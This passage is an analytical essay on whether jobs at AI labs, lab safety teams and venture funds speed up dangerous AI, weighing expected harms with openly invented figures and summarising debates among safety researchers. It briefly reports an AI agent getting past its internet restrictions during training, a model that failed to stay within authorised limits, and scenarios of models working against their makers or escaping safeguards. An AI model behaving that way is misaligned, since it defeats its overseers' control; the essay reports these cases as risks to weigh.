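The labs now say that AI writes most of their code, which could make an additional human worker either less important or more important. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code is not always better code. In March, it polled 130 of its research staff,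 and the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its best model as they would without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

The engineer's colleagues have the same tools, so if everyone at the lab produces four times as much, her share of the lab's progress is the same as before. She still brings AI forward by the same number of minutes, so the harm she does does not quadruple. The number of minutes changes only if humans as a group come to matter more or less compared with AI and computing power.

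Human researchers matter less if AI can replace them. Anthropic tested its models on 129 moments from real research sessions when a human researcher had taken a wrong turn. Its best model in November 2025 proposed a better next step than the human 51% of the time, and its best model in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Anthropic chose these moments because the humans had done badly, and another Claude model judged the results, so the test cannot show that Claude has better judgement in general. But it suggests that Claude is improving at choosing what to do next, the part of research that people still do best.

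Each worker matters more if human labour becomes the bottleneck. Anthropic expects this to happen in code review if Claude writes code faster than people can check it. An extra person who can check code, choose experiments and recognise dead ends would then keep a large amount of AI work from being delayed.

The budget argument suggests a way to tell which effect is larger. If the share of research money that labs spend on people is falling, the next hire probably adds less to the speed of progress, and probably more if it is rising. Nobody outside the labs has this figure for 2026. Cunningham and colleagues report that OpenAI says the share of its research computing power used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months, but they think total spending on AI research labour is probably still small. They also cite an inconclusive attempt to measure how easily computing power can replace researchers.

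They estimate whether AI can already keep speeding up its own development without more people or chips. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. By their calculation, each additional point would have to make AI research 15% more productive for the process to sustain itself. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold productivity gain over a period in which its models improved by 16 points, or about 9% per point. In their view, the fourfold figure is probably too high, but the gain per point is rising. So for now, people and chips limit the pace, and the engineer can't assume that AI writing the code makes her contribution negligible.

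### Whether less time means more risk

Soares argues that even a small loss of time could be serious. In *A note about differential technological development*, he imagines that making AGI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces that many people can do at once. The other 100 consist of four problems that take 25 years each, however many people join in, because each step within a problem depends on the one before. If AGI is 26 years away and capabilities work brings it two years closer, AGI arrives a year before researchers finish, even if that work also completes the other 900 person-years of research.

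Soares invented these numbers to illustrate the point. He thinks the hardest part of alignment is finding the right concepts, and that adding researchers can't speed this up much. Many researchers say their work advances alignment more than capabilities. Soares replies that they usually advance the kind of alignment research that many people could do at once, and leave less time for the slower kind.

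One expert in the 80,000 Hours survey makes a similar point with different numbers. Suppose a problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, and humanity has only 5 years after AGI arrives before somebody causes a disaster. Researchers can solve half the problem in those 5 years. They must solve the other half before AGI arrives, which takes 10 years, so they need AGI to be at least 10 years away.

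In examples like these, lost time matters only if it causes a missed deadline. Nobody knows when the deadline falls, so every lost minute adds slightly to the risk, even though losing 21 minutes would almost never change the outcome. Suppose someone thinks the research could need anything from 0 to 100 years, with every length equally likely, and expects a catastrophe if AI arrives before the research is finished. Each lost year then adds one percentage point of risk, as in the example. If the range is 0 to 20 years, each lost year adds five points.

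A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* thought the important period was the one between understanding roughly how to build AGI and having a strong superintelligence, and guessed that doubling its length would save 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future. If the period would otherwise last five years, adding a year is about a quarter of a doubling and would save 0.13% to 0.26%. If it would otherwise last only one year, adding a year is a full doubling and would save 0.5% to 1%. By this estimate, the one percentage point in the example is too high unless the period is very short. Another commenter expected people to build superintelligence before they understood it, so that there would be no such period.

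### Safety research may need stronger systems

The usual reply to Soares is that researchers learn more about dangerous AI by studying systems that resemble it. Someone in the same discussion gave an example from interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model. Researchers can mostly make sense of the patterns that larger image-recognition networks trained on photographs learn to detect, but not the patterns learned by small networks trained on handwritten digits. If other parts of alignment are like this, some research cannot begin until models reach a certain level of ability, and the years before that are less useful than Soares assumes.

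Stronger models can also do some of the research themselves. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power. People had chosen the problem and designed the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. The experiment is good evidence that AI can speed up research with a clear measure of success, which is mostly the research Soares already thought many people could do at once.

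Bensinger reports that Soares accepts part of the reply. Soares thinks some alignment work will require experience with working AGI, and he wants researchers to run experiments as well as develop theory. But he thinks researchers already have plenty of models they don't understand, so a lack of stronger ones isn't holding them back. He also expects people to have at most a few years after AGI arrives, which is too little time to start a science from scratch.

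Soares recommends that people who do capabilities work anyway not publish it. A secret method usually leaks eventually, but it may speed up other labs much less in the meantime. He would also keep quiet about the fact that something is possible, because knowing this helps rivals work out where to look. Some people think hype does even more damage than publication.

### When arriving sooner could be safer

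The estimate of added risk should combine several effects, including some ways that faster progress could reduce risk. The best known is avoiding a hardware overhang, in which chips pile up while research is slow and AI then improves suddenly. One expert in the 80,000 Hours survey makes the same argument about money. If companies spend more on training now, they have less room to increase spending suddenly when AGI is near, and the world may have more time with models that are almost AGI.

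The overhang argument depends on chips accumulating at much the same rate whether or not AI improves, which is doubtful now that AI companies buy so many of them. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI brings in revenue that pays for more computing power, and note that labs also depend on what investors expect. If the engineer's refusal slows AI a little, it probably slows chip purchases a little too, so the overhang grows by less. 80,000 Hours points out that OpenAI has defended rapid development by saying it gives society time to adapt, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, pursued large projects to expand computing power. This casts doubt on his sincerity, though the charity adds that the argument could still be right.

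Delaying AI also has dangers. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* argues that the years before superintelligence may carry an unusually high risk of engineered pandemics or war between great powers, and that a sufficiently advanced AI might end those risks, so fewer such years would be better. Another of the surveyed experts adds that if AGI comes sooner, fewer organisations will be able to build it at the critical moment. A careful lab might also keep reckless ones out by moving faster.

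Suppose that a year's delay lowers the risk by 1.5 percentage points by allowing more safety research, but adds 0.3 points through a more sudden finish and 0.2 points through pandemics and war. The net reduction is 1 point, the figure used in the example. If the extra research lowers the risk by only 0.4 points, the delay raises the total risk by 0.1 points. Speeding up AI by the same 21 minutes would then save 320 expected lives before adjusting for replaceability, which would give the engineer a reason to take the job.

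An engineer could also count the people who die while waiting for AI to cure diseases. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If transformative AI would quickly prevent a third of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 20 million more deaths. That is 0.25% of people alive today, the same expected loss among them as a 0.25-percentage-point increase in the risk of extinction. If she cares only about people alive today and thinks a year's delay would reduce the risk by less than that, she should want AI sooner. If she also counts future generations, she will usually favor the delay even for a smaller reduction in risk, because extinction would prevent all of their lives and a later cure would not.

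### What the surveyed experts advise

Of the 11 people whose answers 80,000 Hours collected, four advise against capabilities work by default. One thinks its main effect is to hasten the destruction of everything, and another calls people who speed up progress for the sake of better experiments "extremely irresponsible". Four others think the skills and influence gained can outweigh the harm, at least for some people. The remaining three think it depends on the project or on how the work affects relations between labs.

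The count is weak evidence for either view, because half of the 22 people asked did not answer and the charity chose them partly for their known range of views. The respondents' reasons are more useful. Most opponents believe alignment is so far behind that each extra month matters a lot. Supporters mostly believe that one person has little effect on how soon advanced AI arrives, and that someone who learns a lot at a lab can do more for safety later. They all answered before August 2024, while AI still wrote very little of the labs' code, so their views on what one engineer contributes may be out of date.

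The supporters' case looks stronger when put into numbers. To make up for 960 expected deaths, the engineer's later safety work would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by about one in eight million. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 2,000 safety researchers lower it by one percentage point over ten years. That averages one in two million per researcher per year. Even if the engineer, as an additional researcher, achieves only 40% of that, about seven months of her safety work would make up for a year of capabilities work.

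If the risk per year is five points instead of one, she would need about three years. She would also have to move to safety work, and one of the experts who favour such jobs warns that people who keep getting promoted in a comfortable capabilities role may never do so.

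## Safety and support jobs inside an AI lab

One defence of a capabilities job was that the engineer could move into safety work later. Suppose the lab offers her a safety job now. She would test models for dangerous abilities or do alignment research at a company whose main business brings transformative AI closer.

In November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, and joined Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic might cause the disaster. He accepts that an employee usually strengthens whatever a company is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful company should expect to do harm. But he thinks one person's work can do enough good to outweigh this. He knows people who do safety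 work at institutions he trusts much less than Anthropic, and he believes they are right to be there.

### A safety job inside a lab or outside it

In the invented figures from the capabilities example, a year of capabilities work caused 3,200 expected deaths before allowing for replaceability, and an additional safety researcher, at 40% of the average researcher's effect, saved 1,600 expected lives a year. By that rough measure, the engineer's safety job does more good than harm if her research speeds up AI less than half as much as capabilities work would. If a runner-up would have done the same research, the good and the harm shrink by the same proportion, so replaceability can't turn a harmful safety job into a good one.

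She could also do safety research elsewhere, such as at METR, Redwood Research or a government body like the UK AI Security Institute. Suppose the lab's resources would make her 50% more productive than she would be outside it, and that her research would speed up AI development a quarter as much as capabilities work would.

| | Safety job outside a lab | Safety job at the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved by her research | 1,600 | 2,400 |
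| Expected deaths from acceleration | 0 | 800 |
| Net expected lives saved | 1,600 | 1,600 |

The two jobs tie. The lab job would be ahead by 800 lives a year if the lab's resources doubled her output, and behind by 800 if they added nothing. The zero in the table favors the outside job, because labs read what outsiders publish. Still, she now needs to find out how much the lab's resources would add to her work and how much of her work would end up improving its products.

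### What employees can do from the inside

80,000 Hours thinks a lab can offer a safety researcher stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues than she would have outside. Someone who designs the procedure for releasing a model also works alongside the people who must follow it, and may be able to change a release decision rather than criticise it afterwards as an outsider would. Being inside can matter a great deal. In the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI failed to act on warning signs, and only people inside the company could have acted on them in time.

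Managers can withhold these advantages. OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling superintelligence. Several senior members left in the spring of 2024. According to 80,000 Hours, they reportedly left largely because the team had not received what OpenAI had promised. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research asks what a few employees could achieve at an even less helpful company. He imagines a rushed lab whose managers talk about AI risk but don't take seriously the possibility that a model might work against its makers. Ten employees do, but they have little political capital, so their work must use few resources and cause their colleagues little inconvenience, or the company will find it simpler to fire them. Within these limits, they could gather evidence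 of danger to persuade their colleagues, install safeguards that make it harder for a model to escape, and do alignment research. Shlegeris believes that ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk from such a company.

Several readers thought he was too optimistic. He sometimes imagines the ten having 3% of the company's computing power. They would make up about 1% of a research staff of 1,000, and one reader thought their share of computing power would more likely be 0.3%, because the company would value their work less than other research. The same reader thought 0.3% was enough to do something useful, but objected that almost every useful safeguard disrupts other people's work. Even finding out what another team is doing means interrupting someone. The reader's best suggestion was to check the company's internal use of its models after the fact, so that nobody has to wait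 for approval. Another reader warned that the company might stop hiring people who worry about misalignment.

Shlegeris's argument makes safety jobs look most valuable at careless companies, where the first few safety staff may be the only people who would install any safeguards. Anthropic already has many such people, so he thinks one more would add much less to its safeguards, although it may still be a good place for research that other labs can use. 80,000 Hours advises people to prefer a company that acknowledges the risks and has teams working on them. That advice looks safer for the engineer, because she would arrive as a newcomer with no established reputation. In the discussion of Shlegeris's scenario, supporters and critics agreed that at least some of the ten people in it would need unusual political skill.

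### Security and support jobs

The employer's character matters least for security jobs. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without the safeguards its owner runs around it, and nobody can take the copy back. A theft may also help a rival catch up with the leader and so increase the pressure to race. These risks are a good reason to accept the charity's guess that security work does good whoever the employer is. One former OpenAI employee, commenting on *Ten people on the inside*, named better security as the clearest improvement they wished OpenAI would make.

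The Hugging Face attack is another reason to take such a job. An engineer who got OpenAI's controls on its agents to work would have protected outsiders, even without any influence on the company's plans. The case is weaker for someone who expects catastrophe to come from a deliberate decision, because security does not help much if managers choose to release a dangerous model. Managers who trust their security may also train a more dangerous model sooner.

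The effect of a support job depends on whom it supports. 80,000 Hours counts most operations and HR work among the jobs that speed up AI, but guesses that someone who helps a safety team coordinate with the rest of the company often does good. By the same reasoning, a recruiter who fills posts on the security team can reduce risk, while a colleague who hires people to train larger models adds to it.

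Policy jobs are harder to judge. The charity thinks governance staff at labs often do useful work, and credits them with contributing to the US executive order on safe AI. But it also warns of a conflict of interest, because these staff help their company shape the rules for itself and its competitors.

### Safety research that improves the product

When safety research makes a model more useful, the lab sells more and can pay for the next model sooner. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People mark the better answers from a model, and developers train a second model to predict those judgements. They then train the first model by trial and error to give answers that the second model scores highly.

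The method let researchers teach models aims that nobody can write down as a rule, such as being helpful without being rude. It also had great commercial value. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with human feedback to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. Later that year the company used the method in ChatGPT, and a rush of investment into AI followed.

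Critics of lab jobs see the same problem in other safety research. A test for dangerous abilities gives developers a score to improve, and a better understanding of a network's internals may show them how to make it more efficient. Some researchers hope to supervise very capable models with other models, which means building supervisors as good as human researchers before anyone has solved alignment. Remmelt Ellen adds in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* that a report of a dangerous ability can inspire colleagues to build it.

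80,000 Hours replies that the safety jobs it recommends are less likely than most lab jobs to speed up AI, and that some could slow it down. It also expects much alignment research to reduce risk on balance. Carlsmith thinks parts of the AI safety community have been too cautious about safety work that might also advance capabilities.

The engineer has some control over this, because she can choose what to work on. A lab will pay for research that makes its model more pleasant to use even if no one there fears a catastrophe, so her fear adds little to that work. Customers have much less reason to pay for safeguards against a model that secretly works against its makers. If she works on these safeguards, she probably speeds up AI less, and the work is also less likely to happen without her.

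### Safety-washing, reassignment and influence

Safety-washing means using safety work or language to make a company look more careful than it is. Ellen thinks that visible safety research helps labs recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers. If so, even research that fails can do harm, because it reassures people who might otherwise oppose the company.

One of Ellen's readers replied that the safety-washing would happen anyway. If the engineer refused, someone less skilled and less worried about safety would take the job, and the company would look almost as careful as before. Ellen answered that individual decisions are the wrong thing to count. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending lab jobs and explained why, a whole community would learn that the labs had lost the support of people who care about safety. He would rather see labs staffed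 by less talented people who look less trustworthy. This answer supports a public refusal by many people, but it gives the engineer little reason to turn down a good safety job quietly, since nobody would notice.

Ellen had also complained to 80,000 Hours about its job board, which listed lab jobs such as prompt engineer and IT support as ways to help with the world's most pressing problems. The charity took one of them down. A staff member replied that for some readers a lab job could be the best next step, even if it was not a safety job. The charity has since moved partly towards Ellen's view. In 2023, it wrote that "many roles" at leading labs had a high potential to reduce risk. In 2024, it changed this to "some roles", explaining that events in between had made it more concerned about the companies. By August 2026, it listed 39 jobs at Anthropic and 28 at Google DeepMind, and limited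 both lists to safety, policy and security. The limit helps only if the job titles are accurate, because a lab can call almost any job safety research.

A safety job may change even if its title was accurate at first. Ellen points out that managers under competitive pressure can assign researchers work they never signed up for and fire them if they refuse. Ellen had heard third-hand that Google was making DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their time preparing its Gemini model for launch, but he could not confirm it. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other jobs to people who had applied for risk-reducing ones. It advises employees to act if their work changes and no longer has the effect they wanted.

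Critics also doubt that one more researcher can influence what a lab does. Labs are likely to limit their most sensitive information to senior staff, and to restrict it further as the stakes rise. An employee can usually take a concern to the press only once, and a danger that seems obvious to her may not seem so to a politician. Many safety-minded people who worked at OpenAI have already left. 80,000 Hours concedes much of this. It thinks internal complaints and resignations probably make no difference in many cases, and that the hope of changing a company's culture should not be a big reason for joining, so its case for taking these jobs depends on the value of the work itself.

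The reader who disagreed with Ellen about safety-washing thought a worried engineer might have more influence if she worked on a capabilities team. She would see more of what the company was building, and colleagues would find her harder to dismiss than someone whose job is to raise concerns. Both points are plausible, but she would have to keep her convictions among people who don't share them, and the harm from her capabilities work is much more certain than her influence.

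Carlsmith also accepts that Anthropic may already employ too many of the people who worry about AI safety. They may come to think alike or hesitate to criticise their employer, and some would do more good elsewhere. He joined anyway for the particular job of helping to write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He has some sympathy with the objection that the worst danger comes from models that disobey such a document, however well it is written, but thinks a model could also do catastrophic damage by following instructions whose consequences nobody foresaw. Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith* describes him as still working on the document.

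### Whether a careful lab makes the world safer

80,000 Hours would accept even sales or capabilities work at a lab that made the world safer on balance. Such a lab could set an example, warn of danger, share its safety research, use its early models to strengthen other people's defences, and lobby for good laws. The charity's best example is Anthropic's responsible scaling policy of 2023, which set out the safeguards the company would need as its models became more capable. Within a year OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar policies, apparently under Anthropic's influence.

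Carlsmith thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. When he imagines the AI industry without Anthropic, he feels worse about the future. He adds that this comparison should include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, which for many of them might be safety research elsewhere.

In a 2023 forum discussion, one commenter guessed that Anthropic's existence had shortened AI timelines, or soon would, by three to five months, mainly because OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it would have without a rival. The commenter thought no other company had deployed models as good as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so no other company would have put the same pressure on OpenAI. At the invented rate of one percentage point of risk per lost year, three to five months adds 0.25 to 0.42 percentage points, or about 20 to 33 million expected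 deaths. Anthropic would have to reduce the risk by at least that much in other ways to offset this.

An advocate of careful labs disagreed with the guess, arguing that releasing a product three months early does not bring transformative AI three months closer, because researchers would have kept working in the meantime and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it came. The advocate added that early releases get politicians' attention sooner. The commenter answered that early releases attract money and talent, whose effects compound, so the true figure might be higher, though neither of them could measure it.

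The advocate admitted having worried about this kind of acceleration in 2022, but thought that Anthropic added much less to it once ChatGPT had started the rush. This is partly right, because when four companies release 44 large models in a year, one more competitor adds less pressure than when there were two. However, Anthropic is now one of the companies that rivals have to catch, since Claude Fable 5.2 led an independent ranking in November 2026.

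The commenter also expected a careful lab to oppose any law that would seriously slow it down, because it has to attract investors and staff. The advocate replied that large companies have often supported regulation that slows their whole industry. Amodei's 2026 essays on pacing the frontier are some evidence for the advocate's view, although a company gives up little by publishing an essay.

Anthropic's position at the frontier is controversial. Its defenders say that it needs the best models to study how they fail, and that rivals and governments would ignore the example and warnings of a company that had fallen behind. One safety researcher thinks it was probably good that Anthropic pushed the frontier, but that its leaders were either dishonest or bad at predicting whether they would. Carlsmith mentions evidence that some early investors believed the company had committed to not pushing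 the frontier. He thinks it did hold back at first, and gave something up to do so, and he distinguishes breaking a promise from sincerely meaning to hold back but later changing course. That difference matters when judging the founders' honesty, but it matters less to the engineer, who needs to know what the company will do next, because the restraint did not last in either case.

Even if Anthropic does more good than harm overall, its salespeople may do more harm than good. OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably followed Anthropic's 2023 policy with their own because a leading lab had adopted one, and Anthropic would still have been a leading lab if its revenue had been slightly lower. Each extra sale pays for more training and puts a little more pressure on rivals, but makes the company's example hardly any more persuasive. Sales work would help the careful-lab strategy most if Anthropic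 were about to drop out of the leading group, which did not look likely in late 2026.

### Judging a lab by costly actions

80,000 Hours tells applicants to give more weight to what a lab spends and which deals it signs than to its statements. A careless company can publish the same statement as a careful one, but it is less likely to give up revenue or time for safety.

Independent ratings are a reasonable place to start, though they count published policies as well as actions that require a company to sacrifice something. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, asks outside experts to grade the companies based on public material and survey answers. Fortune (2025) reported in December that few of the grades for eight companies were above a C. All eight received a D or an F for existential safety, which covers a company's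 plans for keeping superintelligence under control.

Seven reviewers graded nine AI companies on safety in July 2026. Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, a C+, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers called the whole industry's efforts against existential threats "entirely inadequate", according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The same article notes that the three failing companies had not answered the survey, so their grades may partly reflect how little they disclose. Mistral objected that the method does not suit companies whose models anyone can download.

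A company's overall grade may also be a poor guide to a particular job there. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI above Anthropic in risk assessment because OpenAI ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers. An engineer who wants to test models for dangerous abilities might therefore do better work at OpenAI, despite its lower overall grade.

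The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under a rewritten scaling policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

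Someone who believes in careful labs can defend the change by arguing that if Anthropic stopped while an equally capable but less careful rival carried on, the rival would take the lead and the world might be no safer. But the new pledge applies mainly when Anthropic has a long lead and would lose little by pausing. An applicant can therefore infer much less about the company from it than the old pledge seemed to allow. Three months before the change, Carlsmith wrote that companies' freedom to revise such policies shows the limits of relying on them, especially as competition intensifies.

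The pauses of 2026 are better evidence, because they delayed the companies' work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that after the Hugging Face attack, the company stopped part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models in late September, after an agent got past its internet restrictions during training. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised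 limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

OpenAI shelved a model that was almost ready for sale, which counts in its favour because that is a bigger sacrifice than anything in a policy document. Still, both companies acted after their own controls had failed, and both released new flagship models in November. Neither has yet given up its place at the frontier for the sake of safety. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. If the engineer takes a sales job there because she trusts the company to be careful, much of the good she does will depend on that decision, whereas most of the good she could do in a security job would not.

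## Venture capital and other ways of funding AI

The engineer's second offer comes from a venture fund. People who think AI is dangerous disagree widely about such work. lc ranked investors in Microsoft or Google near the bottom for harm, while one expert in the 80,000 Hours survey thought raising money for a lab was probably worse than a junior technical job there. Both can be right, because some investments give a lab money it could not have found elsewhere and others give it nothing.

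### How money speeds up AI

A lab that raises money can rent more chips to train larger models and run more experiments. It can also hire researchers who would otherwise work on something else. Sometimes an investor supplies computing power directly. Fortune (2023) reported that when Google took a roughly 10% stake in Anthropic for $300 million in February 2023, Anthropic also got cloud computing from the deal.

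Not all of this money makes AI arrive sooner. Factories can produce only a limited number of advanced chips each year, so a lab with new money may just outbid another lab for them. Over several years, though, higher prices encourage manufacturers to build more factories, and more of the money then pays for extra computing power.

A large investment can also attract others. An investor who can't judge a young company's research may trust a respected fund that has already backed it, and a rival may decide it has to match the spending. In January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out, Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft was in talks to invest as much as $10 billion in OpenAI. Google made its deal with Anthropic the following month. Microsoft's plans may have prompted that deal, but ChatGPT itself also gave Google a reason to worry.

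Finally, funding lets new competitors start. A little more money speeds up an established lab slightly, but a new lab may put pressure on all the others for years.

### Who gets the money, and who else would have paid

A company receives nothing when someone buys its existing shares on the stock exchange. The purchase may raise the share price slightly, making it easier for the company to raise money later, but a small buyer's effect is tiny. In a forum discussion about governments investing in AI companies, one participant suggested that governments buy only existing shares in large public companies, to avoid speeding up AI. The participant excluded stock-market listings because a company usually sells new shares in a listing and keeps the money.

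In a private funding round, the company normally sells new shares, so it receives the money. But if the round is oversubscribed, meaning investors have offered more than the company wants to accept, another investor takes the place of any who withdraws, perhaps on slightly different terms.

Seed money, the first outside money a company raises, is more likely than later funding to make a difference. If one investor declines, an unknown team may need months to find another, or may give up. But a famous researcher leaving OpenAI to start a lab probably has many willing investors, so even seed money may be easy to replace.

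| Type of funding | Who receives the money | Likely result if this investor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Existing shares in a public company | The previous owner | Someone else buys them at almost the same price |
| A place in an oversubscribed round | The company | Another investor takes the place |
| Seed money for a famous founder | The company | Other investors pay, perhaps a little later |
| Seed money for an unknown team | The company | The company may start late or never |
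| Computing power in return for a stake | The company | Few other investors could supply it |

### What a venture capital associate does

A venture fund's partners decide how to invest its money, most of which belongs to outside backers such as pension funds and universities. An associate finds companies for the partners to consider. She meets founders, notices when good researchers leave a lab, checks whether a product works and writes a recommendation. After the fund invests, she may help the company find staff, customers and its next investors, and she may promote it publicly.

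She affects the supply of money less than the size of the deals suggests. The fund's backers have usually committed their money already, so if she rejects one AI company, the partners will probably invest in another. She mostly influences which company gets the money. She could even reduce the harm the fund does by persuading the partners to back the accountants' app instead of a new lab, though she would need to argue that the app was the better investment.

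If an engineer who hesitated over a lab's offer goes into venture capital instead, her recruiting could matter more than the money she invests. If she persuades a capable programmer to leave a bank and train models at a lab, she adds a capabilities researcher, with all the harm she was trying to avoid. If the recruit comes from a rival lab, the supply of researchers stays the same.

One forum participant argued that if people who care about AI risk stop becoming venture capitalists, fewer people in the industry will take the risk seriously. The same participant thought an investor should keep checking what would happen if she weren't there and whether she has any influence over the companies. At first, an associate has little power to change what would happen anyway or to influence the companies. She may also find few allies. The investor Jaan Tallinn thinks most venture capitalists reject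 the idea of existential risk from AI partly because they are used to assuming that start-ups do good.

### The argument over ChatGPT and $10 billion

In early 2023, two people who take the danger of AI seriously argued about how much sooner it would arrive if investors spent another $10 billion on it. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his years at OpenAI working on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method the company later used in ChatGPT. He thought the method had contributed little to AI companies' revenue so far, and that others would have developed it anyway.

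A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* disagreed. Christiano calls him Oliver, and he is apparently Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. He guessed that ChatGPT alone had advanced capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed most of this to RLHF.

Christiano replied that ChatGPT had such an effect because people had not noticed how good language models already were, and that they would have noticed before long, probably when GPT-4 was released. He accepted that someone could reasonably call the release very destructive, but he thought it had mainly brought investment forward. He also suspected that Habryka gave ChatGPT too much of the credit. If every important cause of the AI boom, including the founding of OpenAI and Google's decisions about its own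 models, were credited with $10 billion of investment, the total might far exceed the amount by which investment could plausibly have varied.

Habryka therefore estimated the total, guessing that companies and investors would spend $200–500 billion on AI in 2023, including spending inside companies like Google. He thought this could vary by half from one year to another, and that half of the variation depended on how well products did. By these estimates, $50–125 billion depended on how well products did, and $10 billion was 8–20% of that. He found this share believable for the most successful AI product so far.

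A reply in the same discussion defended his $10 billion figure on statistical grounds. Independent causes partly cancel out because some raise investment while others lower it. A hundred such causes, each shifting investment by $10 billion, would typically shift the total by only $100 billion.

Someone else thought his total was far too high. If four large companies each spent $50 billion, and each new worker cost $300,000 in salary and twice that in equipment, each company could hire about 55,000 people, but they had only 100,000 to 200,000 employees each. The commenter guessed that the four companies together would spend about $50 billion, which would make $10 billion a much larger share.

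Christiano was probably happy to accept the $10 billion figure once he saw how broadly Habryka defined AI investment. It was an increase of 2–5% on Habryka's total, and Christiano thought this could bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He guessed that the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT was to bring AGI forward by one to four weeks.

Habryka's own guess was 8–16 weeks. He had long guessed that a dollar spent on AI applications accelerates AI a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research, though he said he was hugely uncertain. He thought the money ChatGPT attracted would speed up AGI three to five times as much per dollar as other money in AI, because a large part of it would go directly towards AGI. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3–10 weeks. The rest of Habryka's estimate came from the chance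 that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race, and from his belief that the extra investment would raise total spending.

Habryka's two guesses about money are consistent with each other if AGI research received 11–26% of all AI investment and applications received the rest. If AGI research received 20%, for example, the average dollar did 2.8 times as much as a dollar spent on applications (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1), and a dollar spent on AGI research did 3.6 times as much as the average dollar (10 ÷ 2.8). If AGI research's share has since risen to half, a dollar spent on it now does 1.8 times as much as the average dollar.

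The boom that followed doesn't show who was right, because nobody knows how much of it would have happened after GPT-4 anyway. Christiano was defending his own work, so his lower figure warrants some caution, but Habryka's higher one depends heavily on a multiplier that he did not derive from data. Christiano's one to four weeks and Habryka's 8–16 weeks differ by a factor of about four to eight, which is small by the standards of this debate.

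Christiano and Habryka agreed that the delay might not be the most important effect. Christiano suggested that more people entering the field probably mattered more. Habryka worried most about the number of competitors, and expected AI to be much harder to regulate with both Microsoft and Google committed to it. Someone replied that giant companies may welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and that sudden progress can frighten the public into supporting regulation.

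### A $10 million investment compared with a year of research

Suppose the engineer's fund invests $10 million in a large funding round at an AI lab, and other investors would have supplied $9 million of that if the fund had refused. The lab ends up with $1 million more than it would have had.

For total spending, the example uses the roughly $725 billion in capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026, as reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Suppose also that 1% more spending in a year makes that year's progress 1% faster. This is higher than the 0.4% used earlier for 1% more researchers, because money pays for chips as well as people. As before, a lost year adds one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe.

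| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Money nobody else would have supplied | 10% of $10 million | $1 million |
| Increase in annual spending | $1 million ÷ $725 billion | 0.00014% |
| Time brought forward | 0.00014% of a year | About 44 seconds |
| Added probability of catastrophe | 0.0000014 years × 1 percentage point per year | 1.4 in 100 million |
| Expected deaths among 8 billion people | 1.4 in 100 million × 8 billion | About 110 |

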